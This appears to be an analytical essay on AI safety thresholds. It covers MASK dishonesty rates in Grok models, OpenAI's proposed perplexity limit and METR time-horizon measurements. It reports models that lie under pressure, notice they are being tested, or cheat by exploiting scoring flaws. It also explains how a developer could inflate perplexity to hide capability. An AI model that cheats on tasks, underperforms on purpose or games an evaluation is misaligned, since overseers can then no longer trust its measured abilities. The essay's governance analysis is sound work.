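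| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | November 2025 | 46% | MASK |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 27% | Modified MASK |
| Grok 4.5 | August 2026 | 0.67% | MASK-Rectified |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 1.90% | MASK-Rectified |

xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 although its rate was far over the limit. xAI explained that the model was for coding and that it did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant, so the result raised no serious concerns. That may be reasonable, but the policy's limit had no exception for coding models, and the same document says that people can use this one for general chat.

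Grok 4 Fast was over the limit when it answered without reasoning first. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), adding a few sentences telling the model to be truthful cut its dishonesty rate from 47 to 21 percent with reasoning, and from 63 to 54 percent without. xAI left these sentences out of the instructions it deployed, but recommended that customers add them if truthfulness mattered for their use. A test result is therefore valid only if the test uses the same instructions as the product. Otherwise, a company could meet the limit with one set of instructions and sell the model with another.

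Grok 4.1's 49 percent is too close to the limit to tell the two apart. If the 1,000 questions were a random sample of such situations, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points.

The test then changed. For Grok 4.20, xAI used "a modified version" of MASK without describing the modification. For the next models it used MASK-Rectified, which no longer counts answers as lies when the model is obviously playing a role, according to xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*. The correction is sensible, but the new rates can't be compared with the old ones. A limit of 50 percent would also hardly restrict models that score below 2 percent.

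By then xAI had dropped the limit. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in effect since 30 June, sets no maximum rate on MASK, so outsiders can't tell when a model has failed. The company still promises to release a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, but the final decision "reflects an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

MASK was a questionable proxy even when the limit applied. A LessWrong post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which a model causes disaster by pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Telling a user a convenient lie under pressure is a different problem from hiding aims from developers, and a model that hides its aims might do well on MASK. xAI also acknowledged that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. In xAI's later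 audits of Grok 4.20, the model mentioned about 9 percent of the time that it might be in a test, and xAI noted that it could have been aware without mentioning it.

A pass rate fits better when the behaviour in the test is close to the harmful act. xAI's 2025 policy also required that a system answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. A model that gives an attacker such an answer has already contributed something to the harm. But the result depends heavily on how the questioner asks. According to xAI, the filter on Grok 4.1 missed 3 percent of restricted biology questions, but 20 percent when testers added text designed to get round it. The model behind the filter might still have refused some of the questions the filter missed. Such a limit should specify the attacks used in testing as well as the questions.

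A trigger should also specify which languages the test must cover. While testing Grok 4.1, xAI found that it had been running its general test of harmful requests only in English, although the test was supposed to cover six languages. The earlier results were therefore not comparable with the corrected ones.

### Counts of incidents

A company can also count what goes wrong in use, such as successful attacks with a model's help or actions a model took without permission. These events are the hazard itself or close to it, so counting them requires few assumptions about test questions. But this measure comes late. California's law on frontier AI, which xAI quotes, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A trigger set at that level could not prevent the first such incident.

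A useful count would cover smaller events that could have led to something worse. Airlines had reported corrosion in the 737's joints for 18 years before the Aloha accident, and a trigger based on those reports could have grounded aircraft in time. An AI company would have to define such events beforehand, have someone with no stake in the product classify them, and divide their number by the amount of use.

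Low counts are also weaker evidence than they look. If a million conversations pass without an incident, and each carries the same independent risk, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in a million, at 95 percent confidence. A service with a billion conversations could then have around 3,000 incidents. This estimate assumes that the company notices every incident. xAI points out that most people use AI in private, which limits what outsiders can report. A trigger set at a fixed count also gives the company a reason to monitor less, because it would then record fewer incidents.

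In its 2026 policy, xAI lists a serious incident among the events that may lead it to retest a model. The company may also temporarily shut down a system if running it would unjustifiably increase a risk. Neither provision sets a numerical threshold or requires the company to act.

### Expert and staff judgement

Once a model does well on every available test, the developer can't use those tests to rule out a dangerous capability and has to ask people instead. Anthropic has faced this uncertainty with at least two models and made opposite decisions about them.

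In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give significant help to someone making chemical or biological weapons. It applied the stricter safeguards even though it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold. Newman and colleagues report that these safeguards included protection against theft of the model's weights and against universal jailbreaks, which are methods of getting around its refusals on almost any subject.

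For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic assessed whether the model could do the work of a junior AI researcher. The model did so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests that they no longer helped rule this out. In the system card, the safety report published with the model, Anthropic said it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools around it. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold.

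The employees had an advantage over any test, because they had used the model for real work and seen where it failed. But they worked for the company that wanted to release it. Even if the 16 were a random sample of staff, the fact that none of them believed the model could do the job would be consistent with up to 17 percent of all staff believing it could. Anthropic also asked them close to the release, when the pressures described earlier are strongest.

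A company could still base a trigger on people's judgement. Before training the model, it would set the question, choose who answers it, and decide how many "yes" answers activate the trigger. The group would include outsiders, and the answers would be anonymous. If 3 of 16 people said yes and that met the threshold, the company would have to apply the safeguards, and managers could not ask those three to reconsider.

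### What experts think of thresholds

The survey by Schuett and colleagues, published through the University of Oxford, is the broadest available record of expert opinion on these choices. In September and October 2024, they invited 268 members of the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 other AI researchers. Of these 379 people, 166 took part. They rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), though not everyone answered every question.

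| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Different types of threshold should use different metrics | 1.13 |
| Panels including governments, companies and others should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
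| A system over a risk threshold may not be deployed, as a strict rule | 0.00 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts broadly agreed that there should be several types of threshold and that companies should not set them alone. Newman and colleagues make the same argument by pointing to food and medicines, where manufacturers do not make the final decision on whether their own products are safe.

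Respondents disagreed most sharply about training compute. Those outside the private sector favoured using it to pick out models for further scrutiny, with an average of 0.79, while those from the private sector averaged −0.17. Respondents also disagreed strongly about whether a capability threshold should decide when to pause development, although most supported a pause if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place.

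The rating most relevant to a pre-committed trigger is the 0.00 for thresholds on the probability and severity of harm. Schuett and colleagues attribute the experts' doubts mainly to unreliable methods for estimating that risk, which is a reason to base a strict rule on something easier to measure. But support for simple numerical thresholds was also lukewarm, since nearly a third of the experts neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical.

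The survey may overstate support for thresholds in general, because it included no direct question about whether they were appropriate. It also predates Grok 4, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, so the respondents had not seen the cases described above.

### Comparing and combining the measures

No measure does well on everything, and the ratings in this table are approximate:

| Measure | Lead time | Fit to the hazard | Cost | Ease of manipulation |
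|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Longest: before training | Loose | Very low | Moderate, through distillation or more efficient training |
| Capability tests | Months, if run during training | Fair for the chosen threat | Low for questions, high for laboratory trials | Moderate, through weak testing |
| Time horizon | Months, with some basis for a forecast | Fair for unsupervised work | High | Moderate, through the choice of tasks |
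| Behaviour pass rate | Short: close to release | Loose for MASK, closer for refusals | Low | High, through instructions or grading |
| Incident count | None for the first incident | Close, if people detect the incidents | Moderate and continuous | High, through less monitoring |
| Staff judgement | Short, unless arranged early | Broad, but hard to check | Low | High, through the choice of people and question |

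Combining two measures can make up for some of these weaknesses. A rule can fire the trigger when either measure passes its threshold, or only when both do.

Suppose that each of two measures misses 20 percent of dangerous models and raises a false alarm on 10 percent of safe ones, and that their errors are independent. Of 100 models, 10 are dangerous:

| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Safe models stopped |
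|---|---|---|
| One measure alone | 2 | 9 |
| Either measure ("or") | 0.4 | 17.1 |
| Both measures ("and") | 3.6 | 0.9 |

Stopping a model when either measure reaches its limit, instead of only when both do, catches 3.2 more dangerous models but also stops 16.2 more safe ones. The change is worthwhile if missing a dangerous model is more than about five times as bad as stopping a safe one. If the danger is catastrophic, the ratio is probably far higher, so a stopping rule should normally need only one of the two measures. The benefit shrinks if both measures fail together, as two tests might if the model recognised both as tests. A capability test and an incident count therefore make a better pair than two sets of questions.

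A trigger that fires when any one measure crosses its threshold is also harder to defeat than one that fires only when all of them do. A manager who wants to avoid a stop has to keep every measure below its threshold, rather than just one. For the same reason, staff should be able to fire the trigger on their own judgement, but not to cancel it once a test has fired it.

An "and" rule suits permission to release a model or restart work, because the developer should have to pass every test. It also suits a measure that gives many false alarms, if the action it triggers is expensive and a miss would do little harm. Testing only models above a compute threshold amounts to an "and" rule, because a model has to exceed both the compute threshold and the test threshold before anyone stops it. This saves money on testing small models, but a dangerous model trained with less compute would not be tested.

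## OpenAI's proposed limit on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed using perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, as a measure between training compute and capability tests. Developers measure it on the model itself, so it reflects better algorithms as well as more computing, and they can do so before post-training begins. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, made the case on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which also included the first published scores for the company's own models.

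### How the score works

The tester takes a text that the model did not see in training. Before each token, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The tester notes the probability p that it gave to the token that actually came, and averages over the whole text:

log-perplexity = average of −log p over all the tokens

The lower the probability a model gives a token, the more that token adds to the total, and a token given a probability of 1 adds nothing. If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, the four terms, using natural logarithms, are 0.11, 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, and their average is 0.83. The last token makes up more than two-thirds of the total. Perplexity is e raised to the power of this average, here about 2.3, which is equivalent to choosing between 2.3 equally likely tokens. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity,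 which engineers also call cross-entropy loss.

OpenAI's test text is a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki connects the scores with new abilities as follows. The middle column converts each score into the probability that the model typically gave to the right token (the geometric mean, assuming natural logarithms):

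| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What appeared at that score |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown; Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" |

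The differences in score look small given how much the models' abilities changed. Pachocki concedes that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score, and he doesn't know which will appear next. A falling score is therefore, at best, a sign that new abilities are coming.

Perplexity may not be a reliable warning of new abilities. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, accepts that the mathematical results came after the upgrade to a model at 0.76, but doubts that this timing establishes a cause. Nearly everything about OpenAI's models was improving over the same years, so many other measures would also have lined up with the new abilities. The graph includes only a handful of models, which makes these explanations hard to separate.

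### What OpenAI proposed and what it left open

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross them until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. He prefers perplexity to ordinary tests because those stop being useful once models score near the maximum, as GPT-4 did on the tests researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3. OpenAI has tracked perplexity throughout.

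Pachocki also worries that AI systems could suddenly become good at pretraining research. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when the model that scored 0.76 suddenly began to solve one after another. He thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027, and that work on monitoring and alignment is unlikely to keep up. A limit on perplexity would apply whether people or AI systems had found the improvements. OpenAI's scores fell steeply in 2026, which Pachocki attributes mostly to long-term investment in research and computing, though AI had already contributed to the design of the latest models.

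Set beside the parts of a trigger, the proposal looks like this:

| Part of the trigger | What the proposal contains |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Models with abilities that people can't understand or monitor |
| Proxy | Log-perplexity, plus unspecified "other measurements" |
| Threshold | None yet |
| Who takes the reading | Nobody named |
| Action | Developers do not go beyond the limit |
| Override | Not mentioned |
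| Restart condition | A "concrete milestone", with one example |

The example milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, tools that read the reasoning a model writes before it answers and look for signs of misbehaviour. Pachocki doesn't choose this or any other milestone. Reuters also found nothing on how anyone would measure the milestone or who would verify it, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that there is no starting date either.

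The range from 0.68 to 0.70 is only an extrapolation of where new abilities might appear, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), so it is not the missing threshold. Because a lower score means a stronger model, companies that wanted to stop short of those abilities would need a limit somewhat above 0.70.

Without a threshold, the rule can't take effect, and teams inside a company don't know what date or level to prepare for. But perplexity would suit an early trigger, because a company could use scaling laws to forecast the score before a training run and decline to start if the model was likely to cross the limit. If the forecast was wrong, engineers would see the score approaching the limit during the run.

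### Comparing one company's score with another's

Pachocki names four difficulties with his measure, one of which is comparing models from different companies. This is hard partly because some tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, produce longer tokens than others. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so a model that uses them gets a higher perplexity even if it predicts the same text as well as a model with shorter tokens.

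This example uses two hypothetical models and a limit of 0.70, with text length measured in bytes. A byte holds one ordinary character of English or code.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a token | 4.0 bytes | 3.2 bytes |
| Log-perplexity per token | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Log-perplexity per byte | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Crosses a limit of 0.70 per token? | No | Yes |

The models predict text equally well, but only B's developer has to stop. That developer could also bring B's score back up to 0.80 by switching to A's tokenizer, without making the model weaker.

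The repair is to divide by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens. Engineers usually express the result in bits, which means dividing by 0.693 as well:

bits per byte = log-perplexity ÷ (0.693 × average bytes per token)

Both models then score 0.29 bits per byte, so a single limit applies equally to both. The old limit of 0.70 per token would have let A improve to 0.25 bits per byte but stopped B at 0.32.

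In a post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) observed that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. On an unadjusted scale, Anthropic's models would therefore look much closer to any fixed limit. Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam quickly replied that OpenAI was not making a specific proposal and that the adjustment was not hard. They are right about the adjustment, but Davidmanheim's complaint was that it is unfair for a company that wants a common rule to leave its rivals to explain why the rule needs adjusting.

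The issue may affect OpenAI's own graph. The company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the scores may not correct for this. If the newer tokens are longer on this code and OpenAI made no correction, the graph understates how much its later models improved. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement. thezvi doubts this but notes that the test uses little text.

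The first figure from outside OpenAI came from Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division. He reported that the company's MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test text, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The scores are directly comparable because Microsoft uses the same tokenizer and had OpenAI's permission to use the text. Suleyman called this access a special case and said other companies might need to report bits per byte and use different test texts.

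Bits per byte still depends on the choice of text. A model trained on a lot of similar code will predict OpenAI's code better than an equally capable model trained mostly on prose. Pachocki acknowledges that this makes code a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3, and says he used it because OpenAI relies on code most today. The text also has to stay secret, because a model trained on it could memorise it and cross the limit without being more capable.

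A neutral organisation could hold the test text and run the test for every company. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks this would be fairly easy. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, its researchers Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) examined a simple version of OpenAI's idea, in which companies would not train any model with a lower perplexity for at least the next few months.

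### Progress after pretraining

A more serious weakness is that perplexity doesn't reflect most of what developers do after pretraining. In the test, a model predicts each token straight away. Post-training can teach the model to work through a problem at length before it answers, which makes it far more capable, but the test doesn't use that ability.

OpenAI models with similar perplexity scores can differ greatly in ability. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart and score about the same, as thezvi notes, but GPT-5.2 could reason through long problems, an ability OpenAI had achieved mainly through post-training. The scores of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 are also similar to each other. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's score would have blocked GPT-4.5, which many people found disappointing, and allowed GPT-5.2.

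The flat stretch had commercial causes. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI was short of chips and researchers had found cheaper ways to improve models than a larger pretraining run. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that the company had about 500,000 of the necessary chips at the start of 2025, and that a run on the old trend would have used at least 200,000 of them. A perplexity limit would give companies another reason to invest in post-training, which would be the only way left to improve their models.

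How much this matters depends on how far post-training can go without better pretraining. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough. In that case, post-training alone could produce an AI researcher better than any human, which could probably build smarter systems despite the limit. Pachocki thinks new abilities come mainly from better pretraining. Progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 supports Larsen and colleagues, while the mathematical results at 0.76 support Pachocki if the lower perplexity produced them.

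The "other measurements" in the proposal could cover what perplexity misses. If the trigger fired when either perplexity or a test of the finished model passed its threshold, GPT-5.2's reasoning would have counted. If it fired only when both passed, a company could still make a lot of progress through post-training without triggering it. Pachocki doesn't say which he means.

### What a low score does not prove

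Pachocki also cautions that perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from Google DeepMind, shows how far the score can diverge from the quality of the answers.

A model can have low perplexity and still give a wrong answer, partly because perplexity averages over all the digits. Veličković and colleagues studied models that copy strings of zeros and ones. Suppose a model copies a thousand zeros perfectly, then gets a string of 999 zeros and a final one, and wrongly writes all zeros again. If it gave the correct last digit a probability of 1 in 1,000 and was almost certain of the rest, the mistake adds only about 0.007 to the average log-perplexity. The researchers prove that, for a wide class of language models, if a model copies one endless pattern with complete certainty,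 there are other strings it gets wrong with a log-perplexity arbitrarily close to zero. They saw the same tendency in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, although its results were noisier.

The other cause is confidence, since the score depends on how sure a model is as well as how often it is right. For yes-or-no questions that a model always answers with the same confidence c, and gets right a fraction a of the time, the formula is:

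log-perplexity = −a × log c − (1 − a) × log(1 − c)

A model that is right 80 percent of the time and 80 percent confident scores 0.50. One that is right 85 percent of the time and 99 percent confident scores 0.70, because each confident mistake adds so much to its score. If models had to stop when they scored below 0.60, only the less accurate model would have to stop.

Veličković and colleagues then checked how often the ranking goes wrong. They trained a model to tell whether a string of up to 16 digits contained an odd number of ones, and saved a copy every 100 steps of training. Lower perplexity should mean higher accuracy, so a perfect correlation between the two would be −1. On new strings of the same lengths as in training, the correlation was −0.94. On strings of 128 digits it was +0.31, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities.

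This was a toy problem, so we should not expect the same numbers from a large model on ordinary text. OpenAI's test is probably nearer the favourable case, since its models have learned from much other code. The dangerous abilities are more likely to involve unfamiliar problems, such as finding a new way into a well-defended computer system. A steady score on familiar code gives little assurance about those abilities.

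Pachocki's remaining caveat is that nobody knows how low the score can go. It can't reach zero, because even the best possible model can't predict exactly what a programmer will type next. A fall from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of the avoidable error if the lowest possible score is 0.60, but only a quarter if it is 0.40. Pachocki expects that close to the minimum, smaller falls will bring larger gains in ability. Limits set at equal steps would therefore allow larger and larger jumps in ability.

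The floor and the lack of a connection to real tasks both make it hard to decide when a limit should begin. This does not much concern Larsen and colleagues, because they think the case for slowing down is already clear.

### Raising the score on purpose

AI companies normally want the lowest perplexity they can get. Under a limit, a company whose model is too strong would want a higher score, which is easy to get. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Such a model could be extremely capable, but it gives a probability of zero to any token containing that letter. Since −log 0 is infinite, one such token in the test text makes the model's perplexity infinite.

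Everybody would notice an infinite score, but a company could raise the score less conspicuously. Suppose a model scores 0.66 when the minimum allowed is 0.70, and the company trains it to give a probability of one in a million to tokens that make up 1 percent of the text. Each of those tokens now adds 13.8 to the total instead of about 0.66, so the average rises to 0.79. The model appears comfortably within the limit but is as good as before on the other 99 percent of the text.

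Overconfidence would also raise the score. By the formula above, a model that is right 80 percent of the time would raise its score from 0.50 to 0.93 by going from 80 to 99 percent confident, without changing any of its answers.

Larsen and colleagues conclude that the rule would need either good faith or competent technical auditors. The auditors would read the training algorithms and data, and might train the model further to reveal abilities the company had hidden. In the example, a little training on ordinary text should restore the missing tokens and bring the score back down. The over-confident model is even easier to correct, because an auditor can rescale its probabilities.

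Auditors would find it harder to judge changes that have an innocent explanation. A company might train its model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in gaps, instead of predicting the next token. It might adopt an unusual tokenizer, or add data that happens to worsen the score in a way that extra training can't easily undo. Larsen and colleagues think it could be unclear whether such changes count as gaming. A rule would have to specify the test procedure in detail and give someone authority to decide doubtful cases.

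In the comments on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman thought a company could surely raise its model's perplexity with almost no loss of the abilities it cared about. Davidmanheim agreed that deliberately making a model do worse on a particular text would be easy, but thought the perplexity of a pretrained model was harder to manipulate than most alternatives. Larsen and colleagues similarly rate a perplexity limit above a promise to write a convincing safety argument, because the limit is at least a concrete number. They expect people would catch the worst cheating and improve the standard.

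### Progress that builds up during a stop

A limit on perplexity stops companies from training stronger base models, but they can still work out how to train them. That progress accumulates unused, and a company can apply it all at once when the limit ends. People who work on AI policy call this an overhang.

Suppose the limit is 0.70 and research lowers the achievable score by 0.01 a month. After a year at the limit, a company could go straight to a model at 0.58. Researchers would have had an extra year to prepare, but no chance to study the models in between. The unused methods could also leak, or a rival could steal them. Stein-Perlman expects that if China stole them, the slowdown would probably end suddenly.

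He also objects that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and he doubts that anyone will soon. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use or, failing that, make them wait before deploying new models.

Larsen and colleagues reply that almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang. Companies that move computing away from research on new capabilities can move it back, and companies that delay deployment build up stronger models internally. A perplexity limit creates somewhat less overhang than a limit on all capabilities because it allows post-training to continue, though this also lets companies get round the limit.

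In their view, an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the damage from faster progress later outweighs the time gained now. If the limit lasts, or companies lift it gradually, the sudden jump may never happen. They would support the proposal much more strongly if it also restricted research on better pretraining algorithms. But such research is harder to observe than a finished model, so enforcing that version would require inspections much more intrusive than a test on a shared text.

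### Support for the proposal

Despite these faults, Larsen and colleagues would like companies to adopt the limit as it stands, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. The limit does not account for post-training, but they see this as a reason to add more limits later, and think a first real standard would make that easier. Davidmanheim would start by halting all training until there are agreed rules.

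Others mainly welcomed the published scores. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around". A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, was unsure perplexity was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than compute, because so much recent progress has come from using compute more efficiently.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed common limits and called the essay the most important thing the company had published in a while. Suleyman fully supported OpenAI's "transparency initiative" and committed Microsoft to sharing its own pretraining progress, but he did not promise in his statement to stop at any score.

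Anthropic had published no comparable scores when thezvi wrote. It had recently sold shares to the public and was in a quiet period until 14 December. That gave it a legal reason to be careful, because any new figure released during the period could expose it to claims that it should have told investors earlier. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to "pace the frontier". Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that this call did not describe its own timelines for developing or releasing models.

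## Setting the level and the safety margin

OpenAI's proposal has a measure but no threshold. To set one, a company has to decide how capable a model must be before it is dangerous, then choose a lower reading at which to stop. There is no agreed method for the first step. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues wanted thresholds to allow for uncertainty but did not agree on how to justify a particular number.

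The second step is mostly arithmetic. Take METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Suppose a company decides that a model becomes dangerous at 80 hours, or two weeks of a skilled person's work. (The figure is invented, and a different one would change the results below in proportion.)

### Working back from the dangerous level

In the worst case, the model scores just under the threshold, and the company carries on and learns nothing more until the next test. Staff then need time to run and score that test, and managers need time to act on the result. The model, or its successor, keeps improving during all of this time.

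growth during the gap = 2^(gap ÷ doubling time)

threshold = dangerous level ÷ growth during the gap

If the time horizon doubles every 4 months, and 4 months pass between one test and action on the next, the horizon doubles once in that gap, so the alarm should be set at half the dangerous level of 80 hours, or 40 hours. In January 2026 METR estimated a faster doubling time, 89 days, for models since 2024. At that rate, the horizon grows about 2.5 times in a gap of 120 days, so the alarm should be set near 39 percent of the dangerous level, or 31 hours.

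A test can also read too low. If the true horizon could be twice the reading, the company has to halve the threshold again.

| Doubling time | Gap | Growth during the gap | Allowance for error | Threshold, if 80 hours is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 120 days | 1.5 times | None | 54 hours |
| 4 months | 4 months | 2 times | None | 40 hours |
| 89 days | 120 days | 2.5 times | None | 31 hours |
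| 89 days | 60 days | 1.6 times | None | 50 hours |
| 89 days | 120 days | 2.5 times | 2 times | 16 hours |

This puts a size on the buffer that Karnofsky proposed in his Carnegie Endowment primer.

The doubling time is itself an estimate, which METR originally put at 7 months. According to a forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, shortening it to about 3.5 months raises the horizon's growth from roughly 3.3 times a year to 10 times. A company that had relied on the older figure would have set its alarm at 54 hours. If the horizon was really doubling every 89 days, the model could have reached 138 hours before anyone acted. The opposite mistake is much less dangerous. If a company set its alarm at 31 hours and the true doubling time was 7 months, it would stop with the model at 46 hours or less.

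The company has more control over the gap. Cutting it from 120 days to 60 raises the threshold from 31 hours to 50 at no extra risk, so a company that tests more often can go further before it has to stop. But the gap can be longer than the scheduled time between tests. thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered events only up to 15 July. At an 89-day doubling time, a month's delay allows another 26 percent of growth.

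Testing a model only at release would add further delay. Anthropic finished training an internal model known as Model 3 in August or September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* It released a variant as Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the date of its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The gap was roughly six to fourteen weeks, and a company's staff can use a model during that time.

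### How scoring rules decide the reading

The threshold must also specify a success rate. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for a 50 percent success rate but only 27 minutes for 80 percent, about a tenth as long, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The upper end of METR's range for the 50 percent figure was over 20 hours. METR thought this was probably noise from limited data, but a company that took it seriously would have to allow for the true time horizon being about four times the estimate, which would lower a 40-hour threshold to 10 hours.

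Cheating makes the reading even less certain. A model cheats when it gets a task marked as complete without doing the work, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. In June 2026 METR reported time horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours, and more than 270 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it counted cheating. METR considered none of them robust. A 40-hour trigger would fire on the two higher readings but not on the lowest.

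An invented example shows how the readings can end up so far apart. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 40-hour tasks. It succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in three and cheats in four. The two readings for Opus 4.5 imply that β, the steepness of the curve in the time-horizon formula, is about 0.6. With that value, the same ten attempts give these results:

| How the tester counts the four cheating attempts | Success rate | 50 percent time horizon |
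|---|---|---|
| As failures | 3 of 10 | About 10 hours |
| Leaves them out | 3 of 6 | 40 hours |
| As successes | 7 of 10 | About 160 hours |

Success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a modest change in the success rate moves the horizon a long way.

None of the three methods of scoring a cheating attempt is clearly right. Counting the attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a success can overstate that ability, and leaving it out does overstate it when the model cheats mainly on tasks it can't do. A company that chooses a method after seeing the results is in effect choosing whether to stop, so the rule has to specify the method beforehand.

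The tests also have an upper limit. In its February 2026 progress report, METR (2026) described even its expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated, and by May it regarded measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. A 40-hour trigger would therefore depend on an unreliable measurement. An AI company could stay within the tested range, as the rule for ageing aircraft does, by setting its threshold at 16 hours or lower, or by treating any higher reading as a reason to stop.

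### The burden of proof

Even with a fixed scoring rule, each reading has a margin of error. Suppose the company is 95 percent confident that the true horizon lies between half and twice its reading. A reading of 70 hours then gives a range of 35 to 140 hours, which includes the dangerous level of 80. Whether to stop depends on whether someone has to prove that the model has reached that level or that it hasn't.

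A company that follows the rule "stop if shown dangerous" stops only when the whole range lies above 80 hours, which takes a reading of 160. If the rule is "stop unless danger is ruled out", the company can continue only while the whole range lies below 80 hours, so it stops at a reading of 40. The tests and the dangerous level are the same under both rules, but the second threshold comes two doublings earlier, which is eight months if the horizon doubles every four months.

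Each rule makes a different kind of mistake. These are the chances that it fires for models of various true horizons, assuming that errors in the logarithm of the reading follow a bell curve:

| True time horizon | Dangerous? | "Stop if shown dangerous" fires | "Stop unless danger is ruled out" fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | No | Practically never | 2.5% |
| 40 hours | No | Practically never | 50% |
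| 60 hours | No | 0.3% | 87% |
| 100 hours | Yes | 9% | 99.5% |
| 160 hours | Yes | 50% | Practically always |

The cautious rule would usually stop a safe model with a horizon of 60 hours, while the permissive rule would miss half the models at twice the dangerous level. Both thresholds would need to be even lower to allow for growth between tests.

How likely danger must be before it triggers a stop depends on how bad a missed hazard is compared with a needless stop. Stopping at a 2.5 percent chance of danger makes sense if a missed hazard is at least 39 times as bad as a needless stop (0.975 ÷ 0.025). Waiting until the chance is 97.5 percent makes sense only if a needless stop is at least 39 times as bad as a missed hazard, which is hard to defend when the hazard is a catastrophe.

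The burden of proof also affects how well a company tests. Vague tests help a company carry on if it has to stop only when someone proves danger, but a company that has to rule danger out has a reason to pay for better ones. Reducing the error from a factor of 2 to 1.5, for example, would raise the cautious threshold from 40 hours to 53.

The main objection to the cautious rule is that poor tests, rather than a dangerous model, can trigger it. GPT-5.6 Sol would trigger it, since one of METR's readings was over 270 hours. Once models outgrow the tests, nobody can use them to rule out danger, and managers may start to regard every alarm as a technicality. False alarms matter less when the response is minor and doesn't require withdrawing the model. Anthropic explained in its *System Card* (2026) that it chose "a wider safety margin" for the filters that block dangerous requests to Claude Fable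 5.1, and accepted that they would also block some harmless ones.

Anthropic used the cautious standard in May 2025, when it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out a biological weapons risk. OpenAI later said it "cannot rule out" a critical level of cyber capability in its GPT-6 Astra model.

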